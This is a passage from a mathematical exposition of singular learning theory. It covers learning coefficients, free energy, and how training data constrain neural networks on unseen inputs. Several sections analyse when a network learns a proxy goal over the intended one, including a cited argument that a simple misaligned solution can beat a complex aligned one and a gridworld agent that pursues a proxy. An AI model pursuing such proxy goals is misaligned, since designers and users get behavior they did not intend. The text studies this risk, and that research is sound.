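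The same polynomials show that λ can be equal on two input ranges while the volumes of low-loss parameters differ greatly. If the network is a polynomial of degree 10 with 11 adjustable coefficients, the model is regular, so λ = 11/2 whether the training inputs are uniform on [−1, 1] or on [−2, 2]. But for small ε, the volume of parameters with K < ε is 2⁵⁵ times larger for the narrower interval, because doubling the range multiplies the k-th power of x by 2^k, and the exponents from 0 to 10 add up to 55. Reaching the same accuracy on the wider interval therefore takes 55 more bits, and this difference is entirely in the constant c of the volume law.

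Demanet and Townsend (2016), in *Stable extrapolation of analytic functions*, study how accurately a function of one variable can be extrapolated when it is known to within ε at equally spaced points on [−1, 1] and is analytic and bounded on an ellipse around this interval in the complex plane. Between x = 1 and the end of the ellipse, the best achievable error is roughly ε^α, where α falls from 1 at x = 1 to 0 at the end of the ellipse. To prove that no method can do better, they construct a function that stays within ε of zero on [−1, 1] and grows to roughly ε^α beyond it.

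For tanh(x), the ellipse ends at about x = 1.86. At x = 1.5, α is about 0.22, so an error of 0.001 on the interval can grow to the order of 0.2, ignoring constants. For tanh(10x), the ellipse ends at about x = 1.012, so a network with steep units can change its behavior almost immediately outside the training range. These are worst cases over all functions of the given smoothness, and a trained network need not come close to them.

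A GELU unit can be even closer to dormant than the leaky gate of the previous section. For example, a network might compute u·x + c·GELU(10(x − 2)), with training inputs between 0 and 1. The unit's output is below 10⁻²² in absolute value on every training input and is 10 at x = 3. The identity theorem applies, so the only perfect solution has c = 0. But ordinary floating-point arithmetic would round the training outputs for c = 0 and c = 1 to the same numbers.

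### Supports that contain no ball

Much training data does not cover any ball of inputs. Text, for example, consists of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so the inputs to a language model are isolated points. Analytic functions that agree on isolated points can still differ elsewhere. For instance, sin(πx) agrees with the zero function at every whole number but is nonzero everywhere in between.

For a finite list of training inputs, K is a sum over the list, as in Murfet and Troiani's work on Turing machines. Lin's theorem covers this case. With a single-number output and squared error, the network's errors on the listed inputs generate the relevant ideal. Including another input on which w\* is also correct can only add a term to K, so λ at w\* stays the same or rises.

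Both outcomes occur in the tanh network, depending on the training inputs. If it is trained only on x = 1, again starting from a = 1, c = 2, b = d = 0, the error generates a smaller ideal and λ is 1/2 instead of 2/3. Changing the weights to b = 0.5 and d ≈ −0.235 keeps the output at zero for x = 1, but the output at x = 3 is then about −0.31. If x = 2 is added to the training set, the errors at the two inputs generate the same ideal as P₁ and P₃ near the starting point, so λ returns to 2/3 and every nearby solution outputs zero everywhere.

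This works for analytic networks in general. Near a given w\*, well-chosen inputs have the same effect as a whole ball of inputs if there are as many of them as there are generators in the shortest list. Isolated training inputs can therefore determine a network's behavior elsewhere if they are varied enough for its size, but the identity theorem does not show when they are.

Images pose a related problem, because natural images lie near a set of much lower dimension than the number of pixels. The earlier linear network a·x₁ + b·x₂, trained on inputs with x₂ = x₁, is a simple analogue. Suppose x₂ is instead x₁ plus independent noise of standard deviation 0.001. The support is now two-dimensional, and λ rises from 1/2 to 1. But an error of 1 in b, with a adjusted to compensate, adds only 5 × 10⁻⁷ to K. With a million examples, this multiplies the posterior density by about 0.6, so the data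 still barely constrain b.

ReLU networks don't satisfy the theorem's other condition. ReLU has a kink at zero, so a ReLU network is linear on each of many regions of input space and can bend at the boundaries between them. Agreement on a ball inside one region extends to the rest of that region but not past its boundary. Aoyagi uses this structure to split K into one term per region. Dormant units, like those in the previous section, drop out of the calculation.

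### One computation for every input

Reusing weights can also settle a network's behavior on new inputs. For example, a bracket counter might add a number a for each opening bracket and b for each closing bracket, then answer true if the total is within 1/4 of zero. The strings `(())` and `))((` both total 2a + 2b, so they get the same answer whatever a and b are. A counter that labels `(())` correctly therefore answers true on `))((`, with no weights devoted to that string.

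Now suppose each position in the string has its own pair of numbers, 1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one, which fits the training data. Changing the value of a closing bracket in first position from −1 to −1.5 leaves every training answer the same. Every properly nested string starts with an opening bracket, so its total does not change. The other training strings have unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so their totals were nonzero whole numbers, and a shift of −0.5 leaves them at least 0.5 away from zero. But the total for `))((` changes from 0 to −0.5, so its answer flips to false.

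Transformers fall between these two designs because they use the same weights at every position but also receive information about each token's position. The two main groups that Li and colleagues found show that the bracket training data do not settle the answer across all the networks that fit them. This finding does not show whether a given counting network could change its answer on `))((` by small steps that preserve its training answers.

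A rule that ignores a feature of the input gives the same answer when the feature changes. An agent that always moves right needs no extra weights to keep moving right when the coin is elsewhere. But whether the training data force a network to ignore a feature depends on whether the feature varied. In the network u·x₁ + v·x₂, suppose x₂ varied independently between 0 and 1 during training and did not affect the correct output. Fitting the data then requires v = 0, so the output is the same at x₂ = 50 as at x₂ = 0. In this case λ is 1, compared with 1/2 in the earlier case where x₂ was always zero and v was free.

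A lookup table shares no computation between inputs. Suppose we add two whole numbers a and b, each from 0 to 52, which gives 2,809 possible pairs. A table with one adjustable entry per pair, trained on 1,000 of them, has λ = 500, and the training data don't constrain its other 1,809 entries. The rule u·a + v·b + s, trained on the same pairs, has λ = 3/2 and gives the right answer on all 2,809. If we train both on every pair, the table's λ rises to 1,404.5 and the rule's stays at 3/2.

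Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, studied a version of this task in which sums wrap around at a prime number such as 53. Each pair enters the network as isolated on–off signals, one for each number, so the identity theorem does not apply. The networks had one hidden layer, with 1,024 units in the main experiment, and squared the input to each unit. They fit the training pairs almost immediately but did badly on the held-out pairs for a long time before improving sharply, a delayed improvement called grokking. In curves averaged over 100 random seeds, the LLC estimated from the training data alone rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on the held-out pairs climbed.

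K was computed without the held-out pairs, so getting them right cannot have lowered the LLC directly. More likely, the networks changed how they computed the training answers, and the new computation also worked on the held-out pairs.

Their formulas do not predict this fall, so the evidence for it is the measurement. For a memorizing solution whose first layer stays fixed, they give a coefficient of at most pK/2, where p is the prime and K here is the number of hidden units. For a typical generalizing solution, they give K(3p − 1)/2. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, the coefficient is at most 27,136 for the memorizing solution and 80,896 for the generalizing one. The two are hard to compare, though, because the first formula counts only output weights.

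Panickssery and Vaintrob reported similar results in a hackathon project, *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* (2023). They came to believe such estimates should be able to distinguish generalization behaviors in industry-scale networks. Results on modular addition are weak evidence for this, because one compact rule covers every possible input.

### Testing whether an unseen output is settled

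A network's training outputs settle its behavior at an unseen input x′ exactly when no change of the weights alters the output at x′ while keeping every training output fixed. In that case, the behavior at x′ adds nothing to λ.

Suppose we replace a network with its first-order approximation around its initial weights. Let r be the number of linearly independent gradients of the output with respect to the weights across the training inputs. Cullen and colleagues prove that λ = r/2 for this linear approximation. If the gradient at x′ is a linear combination of the training gradients, no weight change can alter the output at x′ without also altering the output at some training input. Adding x′ to the training set, labeled with the network's own output, then leaves r and λ unchanged. Otherwise, some weight change alters the output at x′ and at no training input, and adding x′ raises λ by 1/2.

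For a network that is not linear in its weights, gradients at a single setting of the weights can wrongly suggest that training on one input settles the output at another. In the tanh network at a = 1, c = 2, b = d = 0, the gradient of the output at every input is a multiple of (0, 1, 0, 2), in the order a, b, c, d. But training on x = 1 alone does not settle the output at x = 3. With a and c fixed, changing b to 0.5 and d to about −0.235 keeps the training output at zero and changes the output at x = 3 to −0.31. A reliable test therefore has to move away from the starting point, along the set of weights that fit the training data perfectly.

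The test also needs a tolerance. Because n examples are too few to rule out weight changes that raise K by much less than 1/n, a practical test should check whether such a change can alter the output at x′. The nearly dormant GELU unit passes the exact test because its output weight must be zero, but it fails the practical test at any realistic n.

The test applies to one valley at a time. Suppose no counting network can change its answer on `))((` without leaving its valley, and no nesting network can either. The two kinds of network would still disagree on that string, but neither answer would add to λ. Any difference between their coefficients would have to come from how they compute the answers they share.

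## Can a proxy goal and an intended goal differ through implementation cost alone?

A proxy goal and an intended goal can sometimes differ through implementation cost alone. Implementation cost is the part of λ that depends on how the weights produce the training outputs. If one network pursues the proxy goal and another the intended goal, a difference in implementation cost shifts the posterior toward one of them. Either goal can have the lower implementation cost, or the two can be equal. The small networks in this section are illustrations worked out from the definitions, not published examples.

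### Counting independent changes to the training outputs

In many cases λ comes down to a count. Change each weight slightly and record how every training output responds. Some of these responses are combinations of others. The number of linearly independent responses is the rank r of the map from parameters to training outputs. If the rank is r at w\* and at every nearby setting of the weights, then

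λ = r/2.

This follows from the constant rank theorem, a standard result from calculus, which gives coordinates near w\* in which the training outputs depend on only r numbers u₁, …, u_r. The u_j change the outputs in linearly independent directions, so with squared error K lies between two positive multiples of u₁² + … + u_r². Near w\*, K therefore behaves like the loss of a regular model with r parameters.

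Cullen and colleagues also prove a version of the earlier rule for linear approximations, λ = r/2, for networks that are not linear in their weights. Suppose the loss depends on the weights only through a smaller list of numbers, the weights can move that list in every direction, and the model is regular when written in terms of the list. Then λ is half the length of the list. They apply this to networks with d inputs, one output and at least d hidden units that square their input. Such a network computes a quadratic polynomial, which has (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 coefficients, so λ = (d + 1)(d + 2)/4 as long as the matrix of quadratic terms at the solution has full rank. With ten inputs, every such solution has λ = 33, however the polynomial is split among the hidden units, and whether the network has 10 hidden units and 121 parameters or 1,000 hidden units and 12,001 parameters.

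The rank is not always constant near w\*. Two bounds still hold:

- λ is at least half the rank at w\* itself. The r independent responses can serve as r coordinates, and K is at least a constant times the sum of their squares.
- λ is at most half the number of independent directions that lead off the surface of solutions through w\*, as shown earlier for smooth surfaces.

*Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (Kurumadani, 2024) gives an example where λ falls between the two bounds. Someone picks one of two coins at random and flips it twice. The model gives the coins heads probabilities of 1/2 + θ₁ − θ₂ and 1/2 + θ₂, and both coins are actually fair. Changing θ₁ shifts the average bias, which affects the data at first order. Changing θ₂ moves the two biases in opposite directions, so the first-order effects cancel and only a second-order effect remains. Near the solution, K is about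 θ₁² + 8θ₂⁴. The rank there is 1 and two directions lead off the solution, so λ must be between 1/2 and 1. Kurumadani's rule, which requires some independence conditions, counts a direction as 1/k if its effect first appears at order k, and λ is half the total. Here λ is (1 + 1/2)/2 = 3/4.

Murfet and Troiani derive a similar count for Turing machines. For each entry in the instruction table, they list how many single misreadings of it would flip the answer on each input. The number of linearly independent lists is the rank of the loss's matrix of second derivatives, and λ is at least half that rank. In their machine that looks for an A, 24 of the 30 lists contain only zeros, and only four of the other six are independent because two combinations of errors cancel. So λ is at least 2, whereas 30 ordinary parameters would give 15.

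### A proxy and an intended goal with equal coefficients

Consider a simplified version of the agent that learned to move right. Let c be 1 if the coin is at the right-hand end of the level and 0 if it is not, and let an output of 1 mean "move right". The network computes

f = b + u·v·c.

In training c is always 1 and the correct output is 1. Two solutions are:

- the proxy, with b = 1 and u = v = 0, which outputs 1 wherever the coin is;
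- the intended solution, with b = 0 and u = v = 1, which outputs c.

The loss gap is K = ½(b + uv − 1)². The rank cannot exceed 1 because there is only one distinct training output, and it is never 0 because raising b always raises that output. The rank is therefore 1 everywhere, so λ = 1/2 at both solutions.

They also lie in the same valley. If u = v = t and b = 1 − t², then as t goes from 0 to 1, the training output stays at 1 while the output at c = 0 falls smoothly from 1 to 0. The training data therefore doesn't show where the network stops following the proxy.

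The constant terms can still make one of the two more likely under the posterior. Suppose the prior for u and v is uniform between −2 and 2, and the prior for b is uniform between −3 and 5. After many training examples, networks whose output at c = 0 is within 0.1 of the proxy's have about 11.7 percent of the posterior probability, and networks within 0.1 of the intended output have about 3.5 percent. The proxy is about 3.4 times as likely because many pairs of u and v have a product near zero. More training data with c = 1 would not change this ratio.

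### A proxy and an intended goal with different coefficients

Now take a network with two ReLU units and an output bias:

f(s) = a₁·relu(w₁s + t₁) + a₂·relu(w₂s + t₂) + b,

where relu(z) is the larger of z and 0. It has seven parameters. We can read s as the gain or loss from some decision and f(s) as the value the network assigns to it. Training inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, and the correct output is s.

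Solution P is relu(s + 2) − 2. Unit 1, relu(s + 2), is on for every training input, and the bias of −2 cancels the added 2. Unit 2, relu(s − 3), is dormant because its output weight is 0. P outputs s for every s above −2, and −2 otherwise.

Solution Q is relu(s) − relu(−s). Unit 1 handles gains, unit 2 handles losses, and the output is s for every s.

P and Q both fit the training data perfectly. At s = −5, P outputs −2 and Q outputs −5. If the intended goal is to value every outcome at s, P is a proxy that treats all losses beyond 2 as equally bad.

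The table lists how the training outputs respond to a small change in each parameter.

| Parameter changed | Effect on training outputs at P | Effect on training outputs at Q |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | adds a multiple of s | adds a multiple of s where s > 0 |
| t₁ | adds a constant | adds a constant where s > 0 |
| a₁ | adds a multiple of s + 2 | adds a multiple of s where s > 0 |
| w₂ | none | adds a multiple of s where s < 0 |
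| t₂ | none | adds a constant where s < 0 |
| a₂ | none | adds a multiple of s where s < 0 |
| b | adds a constant | adds a constant everywhere |
| Independent changes | 2: shift, tilt | 4: shift and tilt on each side of zero |
| λ | 1 | 2 |

At P, every possible change shifts or tilts one straight line. The rank is also 2 near P, so the learning coefficient λ is 1.

The rank is not constant near Q. At Q both units switch at s = 0, so changing b has the same effect as changing t₁ and t₂ together, which leaves four independent responses. If the two switching points move apart, these changes no longer have the same effect and the rank rises to 5. It cannot go higher, since *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) proves that the rank is at most the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units. One parameter per hidden unit is redundant because doubling the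 unit's input weights and halving its output weight leaves the network's output unchanged.

The two bounds still show that λ = 2 at Q. The rank at Q is 4, so λ is at least 2. The solutions around Q have three free directions: one rescaling for each unit, and a joint move of both switching points with b adjusted to match. The other four directions leave the solution surface, so λ is at most 2.

With λ = 1 at P and λ = 2 at Q, the posterior odds at equal loss favor the region around P by a factor of about n, up to constants. Neither network's answer at s = −5 affects this factor.

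### What the extra cost of Q pays for

It would be easy to conclude that valuing large losses correctly costs more than clipping them. Changing P slightly shows that this is wrong.

If t₁ rises from 2 to 10 while b falls from −2 to −10 at the same rate, the training outputs don't change, so the network stays in the valley. At the end it computes relu(s + 10) − 10, which outputs −5 at s = −5, just as Q does. Its rank is still 2 and λ is still 1.

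This network still clips losses, now at −10. Unit 2 can remove the clipping altogether:

f(s) = relu(s + 10) − relu(−s − 10) − 10.

This function equals s for every s, so it is the same function as Q. But here unit 2 switches on only when s is below −10, so it is dormant in training and λ is 1.

Q therefore has a higher coefficient because of where its units switch. For any number k, the network relu(s − k) − relu(k − s) + k outputs s everywhere. If k is between −1 and 1, both units switch inside the training range, the data constrain the line on each side of k separately, and λ = 2. If k is at or beyond either end of the range, a single line covers all the training data and λ = 1. Moving k from 0 to −10 thus lowers the coefficient from 2 to 1 without changing the network's function.

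The whole path lies in one valley, so a valley can contain solutions with different coefficients. At large n, the posterior within this valley concentrates on solutions with λ = 1, which include networks that clip at −2, at −10 or not at all.

Among the solutions with λ = 1, the prior determines how likely each output is at s = −5. Suppose w₁ and a₁ are fixed at 1, unit 2 is always off, and the prior for b is uniform over a wide range. Networks that fit the training data then have t₁ above 1. If the prior for t₁ is uniform between 0 and 20, about 79 percent of these networks output −5 at s = −5. If it is uniform between 0 and 6, only 20 percent do. A network that outputs s exactly for all s also needs unit 2 to switch on exactly where unit 1 switches off. The prior probability that these points match within a small tolerance is low, but it does not depend on n.

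The comparison also reverses if the goals are swapped. Suppose the designers want losses clipped at −2, perhaps because a bankrupt firm cannot lose more than it owns. P then has the intended goal and Q has the proxy, and the same factor of n favors the intended goal, because that factor doesn't depend on which behavior the designers wanted.

The number of on–off patterns explains the implementation cost more generally. On training inputs, P's units have one pattern, with unit 1 on and unit 2 off, while Q's have two, one for gains and one for losses. Within each pattern, a ReLU network with one input computes a straight line, so each pattern allows at most a shift and a tilt. *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves a related result for deep networks: the largest rank that any choice of inputs can produce depends only on which activation patterns the network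 can reach. Only the patterns that occur in training contribute to the rank that determines λ.

Implementation cost also depends on what the architecture makes easy. If the two-unit network has a direct connection that adds a term k·s to its output, then setting k = 1 and b = 0 with both units dormant gives s everywhere at λ = 1, and no unit has to switch at a carefully chosen point. For Turing machines, Murfet and Troiani describe a simulator with a built-in lookup table that skips part of a program and returns the answer directly, which removes the skipped part's structure from the geometry. They conclude that it is probably unreasonable to expect a single natural geometry for each program. A claim that one goal is simpler than another, in the sense of λ, is therefore incomplete until it specifies an architecture and a way of implementing each goal in it.

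### Changing the cost of a rule in trained networks

The bracket task shows that implementation cost can change in trained networks even when the rules agree on every example. The nearly nested strings that Wang and Murfet added raised the estimated coefficient of networks that check nesting and left that of counting networks about the same. If learning favors lower coefficients, fewer new networks should then learn to check nesting.

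They trained 100 new networks on each version of the data, combining ten random seeds with ten shuffles of the dataset. They scored each network by its accuracy on strings such as `))((`, which only the nesting rule classifies correctly. On the original data, most networks counted and some checked the nesting, and the average score was 0.310. On the data with nearly nested strings, all 100 networks counted, and the average score was 0.004.

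In a companion experiment, the researchers added strings whose totals are off by one extra pair of brackets and whose running total of openings minus closings is below zero more often than above it. They expected these strings to raise the coefficient of counting networks. Instead, the coefficient fell for all networks, and fell most for those that check nesting. The gap still moved in favor of nesting, and the average score of newly trained networks rose to 0.497. Wang and Murfet suggest that their method, which predicts the effect of very small changes to the data, may not work for changes of this size.

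In both experiments, the rule whose λ fell relative to the other's became more common. But the added strings could also have affected learning in another way. A network partway through learning to check nesting may get nearly nested strings wrong, and gradient descent would then push it away from that rule before any difference in λ between the finished solutions matters. The experiments cannot separate this effect from a preference for lower λ.

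### When the training losses differ slightly

Exact ties in training loss are a special case. Let solution A have the lower coefficient and solution B the lower loss. Write Δλ for λ_B − λ_A, and Δloss for the extra loss per example at A. Leaving out terms that stay bounded and terms of order log log n, the log of the posterior odds for A over B is

Δλ · log n − n · Δloss.

The odds are even when

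n / log n = Δλ / Δloss,

where log is the natural logarithm. The left side increases with n once n is above about 2.7. In the usual case, where Δλ is much larger than Δloss, the posterior therefore favors A until n reaches this critical sample size and B after that.

Suppose the correct output for the two-unit network is s for gains but 0.9·s for losses. A network like P, with unit 2 dormant, can only produce a straight line over the training range. The best line is 0.95·s + 0.025, and its loss is about 0.000104 above the minimum. A network that uses unit 2 to add a bend at zero, such as 0.9·relu(s + 2) − 1.8 + 0.1·relu(s), fits exactly. Its output can change in four independent ways, by shifting or tilting the whole line or by shifting or tilting only the part for gains, so its λ is 2, compared with 1 for the straight line. With Δλ = 1, the condition is n / log n = 9,600, which gives n of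 about 112,000.

| Training examples | Posterior odds, straight line to bent line (ignoring constants) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 to 1 |
| 10,000 | 3,500 to 1 |
| 50,000 | 270 to 1 |
| 112,000 | 1 to 1 |
| 200,000 | 1 to 5,600 |

The straight line's advantage is largest at n = Δλ/Δloss, which is 9,600 examples here. At that point, one more example adds as much to the advantage through the lower coefficient as it removes through the worse fit.

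These numbers depend on the constant terms. The crossing moves to about 159,000 examples if those terms favor the straight line by a factor of 100, and to about 62,000 if they favor the bent line by the same factor. Random variation between datasets has an effect of similar size. With unit noise in the outputs, the total loss difference at 112,000 examples has a mean of 11.6 and a standard deviation of about 4.8, so different datasets of that size would favor different solutions.

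Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the same formula to argue that a network can learn something other than the intended behavior even when the training set specifies that behavior perfectly. In their scenario, solution A is simple but misaligned, and solution B is complex but aligned. With enough data the posterior concentrates on B, but with less it concentrates on A, a simplification of what the designers intended.

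The critical sample size grows as the loss difference shrinks. With Δλ = 1, it is about 117,000 examples for a difference of 0.0001 per example, and about 17 million for a difference of 0.000001. If the losses are equal, as they are for P and Q, there is no critical size.

A gridworld experiment shows this kind of progression in an agent. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the free energy formula to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. The extended formula replaces the loss gap with regret, which is the difference between the best achievable average reward and the average reward the agent's policy earns.

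An agent was trained to take the shortest path to a piece of cheese. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability. It then learned to head reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and finally to go straight to the cheese. At each change, regret fell sharply and the estimated LLC rose sharply. Heading for the top left is a proxy for reaching the cheese, and it had a lower estimated LLC and higher regret, which is what the formula requires for a solution to be preferred early and replaced later.

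However, the formula describes how a posterior changes with the number of examples, while the gridworld measurements follow one agent through training. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues hypothesize that training steps play the role of sample size. In support, they cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues in which small transformers learned to solve regression problems from examples in their input. The networks first approached a solution that generalizes, then converged to one that memorizes and has a higher estimated coefficient. In the gridworld, the proxy was the solution with the lower estimated coefficient.

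## What changes if the unseen inputs are rare, or if every possible input counts?

If an unusual input appears in training even once in a million examples, the network's output on it counts in full toward λ. In a dataset of realistic size, though, that output may add almost nothing to the free energy. If every possible input counts, including those that could never appear in training, behavior on new inputs adds to a different quantity, the number of bits needed to pick out networks that give the same outputs everywhere.

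### Inputs that are rare but possible

In the network f = u·x₁ + v·x₂, let x₂ be +1 or −1 with total probability p and zero otherwise. The noise has variance one, and the true weights are u₀ and v₀. If x₁ varies independently and the average of x₁² is 2, the loss gap is

K = (u − u₀)² + (p/2)·(v − v₀)².

For any p above zero, whether 1/2 or 10⁻¹², the loss has a quadratic minimum in both parameters, so λ = 1. At p = 0, the loss doesn't depend on v, and λ drops to 1/2.

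The free energy changes smoothly instead. We can see what v adds by fixing u at its true value and giving v a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1.

1. Let S be the number of training examples with x₂ ≠ 0. Only these examples carry information about v.
2. Let v̂ be the value of v that fits them best. Any other v has a total training loss that is higher by ½S(v − v̂)².
3. The posterior weight, relative to the best fit, is the average of exp(−½S(v − v̂)²) over the prior. This Gaussian integral equals (1 + S)^(−1/2) · exp(−S·v̂² / (2(1 + S))).
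4. Its negative logarithm is ½ log(1 + S) + S·v̂² / (2(1 + S)).

The last term is at most v̂²/2, so it stays bounded as the amount of data grows. S is about np, so v adds about ½ log(1 + np) to the free energy. The table uses p = 10⁻⁶.

| Training examples n | Expected examples with x₂ ≠ 0 | Nats added by v | Nats added if x₂ were always ±1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.01 | 0.005 | 4.6 |
| 10⁶ | 1 | 0.35 | 6.9 |
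| 10⁸ | 100 | 2.3 | 9.2 |
| 10¹⁰ | 10,000 | 4.6 | 11.5 |

At 10,000 examples, 99 datasets in 100 contain no example with x₂ ≠ 0, so they constrain v no more than if p were zero. Once np is large, v adds about ½ log n − ½ log(1/p). The ½ log n term adds ½ to λ. The rest is a fixed reduction of 6.9 nats, which belongs to the constant term.

The slope of ½ log(1 + np) against log n is the exponent that v contributes at a given sample size. It is 0.005 at 10⁴ examples, 0.25 at a million and 0.495 at 10⁸. *Predictability, complexity and learning* describes the general effect with an analogy from physics, in which more observations "cool" the system, so the learner probes models closer to the target. Here v matters only once the learner probes models with K below p/2.

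This discount can make the posterior favor a proxy over the intended rule. Suppose a larger network has two regions with equal prior weight. In one, the network computes u·x₁ and ignores x₂. In the other, it computes u·x₁ + v·x₂, and the true v₀ is 1. Ignoring x₂ lowers λ by 1/2 but raises the loss by p/2, or 5 × 10⁻⁷ per example. By the formula for the critical sample size, the posterior should favor the region that ignores x₂ until n reaches about 17 million, with odds of 21 to 1 at 10 million examples.

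The direct calculation gives odds of about 45 to 1 the other way. Ten million examples include about ten with x₂ ≠ 0. Ignoring x₂ on those ten carries an average penalty of 5 nats, while learning v carries a penalty of ½ log 11, or 1.2 nats. (With v₀ = 1, the bounded terms average out to zero.) The formula goes wrong because it bases the penalty for v on all ten million examples, when only about ten of them constrain v.

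A small training loss from rare inputs can also become a large loss on another distribution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the loss on a new distribution as the training loss plus a term for the change of distribution, and notes that perfect behavior on the training support need not constrain behavior on the deployment support. If x₂ is ±1 on half of the deployment inputs, a network that ignores it has an average loss of 0.25, which is 500,000 times its training loss. If p were 0, the training loss would be zero, so no multiple of it would bound the deployment loss.

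λ can also mislead at finite n for reasons other than rare inputs. In a forum note, Vaintrob discusses a regime in which no basin around a singularity controls the free energy. To first order, each neuron instead contributes a fixed number of degrees of freedom. He reports that experiments confirm this prediction.

### Bushnaq's bound

Bushnaq's September 2025 bound drops the assumption that inputs come from a fixed distribution. He modeled it on Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of Bayesian learning over computer programs. The total error of Solomonoff induction, beyond the noise in the data, is at most the length of the shortest program that generates the labels.

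The prior in his version is uniform over programs of one fixed length, but simple programs still get more weight. A short program can be padded to that length with bits it never uses, and since those bits can be anything, many programs of that length do the same thing. Free directions in a network's parameters have the same effect.

For networks, the corresponding limit is the sum given earlier, C(w\*, ε) + Nε + the total error of w\*. C counts the bits needed to pick out the matching set, the parameters whose log-probabilities stay within ε bits of those of w\* on every input. The proof is short:

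1. A Bayesian learner predicts one label at a time and updates after each. Multiplying its predictions together gives the probability it assigned to the whole sequence of labels. This equals the prior average, over all parameter settings, of the probability each setting gives to the sequence.
2. Every term in the average is positive. Dropping all settings outside the matching set can therefore only lower it.
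3. A setting inside the matching set gives each label at least 2^(−ε) times the probability that w\* gives it. Over N labels, that is a factor of at least 2^(−Nε).
4. The learner's probability for the sequence is thus at least the prior share of the matching set, times 2^(−Nε), times the probability under w\*. Taking −log₂ turns the three factors into C, Nε and the error of w\*.

No step uses the way the inputs were drawn. They can change character halfway through, and the bound still holds.

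The reference network can be any network in the prior range, and ε can be any tolerance. A smaller ε reduces Nε but increases C, so the best ε shrinks roughly like 1/N.

### The maximum over inputs and the average over training data

V(ε) depends on the average loss gap over the training distribution, while Bushnaq's matching set depends on the worst possible input. One badly mismatched input excludes a network from the matching set however rarely it occurs, but it would have little effect on the average if it were rare enough.

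In the rare-input example, C therefore has the same value whether p is one half, one in a million or zero. Bushnaq describes this as the tradeoff for describing prediction error in general. The average error on past data is enough to predict the average error on future data if the input distribution is fixed, but otherwise any input could come next.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* describes λ in similar coding terms. It proves that a two-part code, which sends the network and then the data given the network, can have an excess length governed by the LLC. The receiver of that code only has to recover data from the training distribution, whereas C is the length of a message that lets the receiver recover the network's outputs on every possible input.

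As shown earlier, C is at least −log₂ V(ε) when w\* fits the training data perfectly. Bushnaq reversed his original guess in a later version of his post and agreed that C should be at least that large.

### Both costs in the two-parameter network

Let x₁ be √2 or −√2, and let x₂ be zero in training but anywhere between −√2 and √2 on other possible inputs. The prior for u and v is uniform between −1 and 1. Since the outputs are numbers with Gaussian noise, the comparison replaces log-probabilities with the KL divergence at each input, which equals half the squared difference between two networks' outputs.

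Measured on the training inputs, the networks within ε form the same strip as before, which contains a share ε^(1/2) of the prior. Picking them out takes ½ log₂(1/ε) bits, so the exponent is λ = 1/2.

The largest divergence over all possible inputs is (|u − u₀| + |v − v₀|)². The networks whose largest divergence is at most ε form a diamond of area 2ε, which is a fraction ε/2 of the prior. Picking them out takes log₂(1/ε) + 1 bits, so the exponent is 1. At ε = 10⁻⁶, this takes 21 bits, compared with 10 when only the training inputs count.

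The second number depends on what counts as possible. If x₂ can be a hundred times larger, the diamond is a hundred times narrower in the v direction and C rises by 6.6 bits. If x₂ has no upper limit, any error in v produces an arbitrarily large mismatch when x₂ is large enough. The matching set then has no volume, so C is infinite and the bound is uninformative. Bushnaq recommends leaving out inputs that the learner will certainly never meet, such as images above some brightness, to get a tighter bound.

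With yes/no labels and Bushnaq's own tolerance, both exponents double, to 2 and 1. Log-probabilities change in proportion to an error in the weights, while KL divergence changes with the square of that error. A tolerance of order 1/N in log-probability therefore requires setting each weight to a precision of about 1/N, although N examples only determine it to about 1/√N. For the two-parameter model, the leading term of the bound is 2 log₂ N bits, or about 40 bits for a million inputs. A Bayesian learner with two ordinary parameters loses about 20 bits, plus a constant.

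### A cost that belongs to the function

C counts every matching network in the prior range, however it computes its answers, so two networks that agree on all possible inputs have the same C even if their LLCs differ. For example, the two earlier relu networks have LLCs of 2 and 1, but they have the same C because both output s everywhere. At small ε, the implementations that leave the most freedom in the weights dominate the function's volume.

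This changes the earlier comparison between P, which clips losses at −2, and a network that values every outcome at s. Suppose the possible inputs run from −5 to 5.

- To output s over this whole range, a network can keep one unit on throughout and the other off. Its outputs can then change in two independent ways, a shift and a tilt, so the exponent is 1 in KL units.
- To output s with losses clipped at −2, a network needs a bend inside the range. The position of the bend is a third number to get right, so the exponent is 3/2.

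At ε = 10⁻⁶, the clipped function needs about 10 more bits, ignoring constants. On the training inputs alone, both functions can have λ = 1, because no training input reaches the bend. If the designers want clipping, the extra 10 bits count against the intended goal.

### What remains open

Bushnaq asks whether C generally scales like a constant times log₂(1/ε), as −log₂ V(ε) scales like λ log₂(1/ε). The comparison lemma that Lin proves suggests that it does for networks that are analytic in their weights and have a bounded set of possible inputs. For these networks, the largest error over all inputs and the average error over a distribution covering them both lie between constant multiples of the same sum of squares. The exponent near w\* is therefore the LLC that w\* would have if training covered every possible input and used the network's own outputs as labels. As with the relu networks,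 an implementation elsewhere in the prior range could have a lower exponent and determine C. In KL units, this exponent is 1 for the two-parameter network. This argument is a sketch, and Bushnaq does not claim it.

How much larger C is depends on the network. In the two-parameter example, the exponent doubles. For the degree-10 polynomial from an earlier section, widening the input range from [−1, 1] to [−2, 2] leaves the exponent at 11/2 and adds 55 bits through the constant. Neither example indicates what to expect from a large trained network.

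His third question is whether the sampling methods used to estimate λ could also estimate C. They could estimate an average over a broad set of inputs, because the network's own outputs can serve as labels (much as in estimating the LLC under a changed distribution). The maximum over all inputs is harder to estimate, because sampling could easily miss the one input where two networks disagree.

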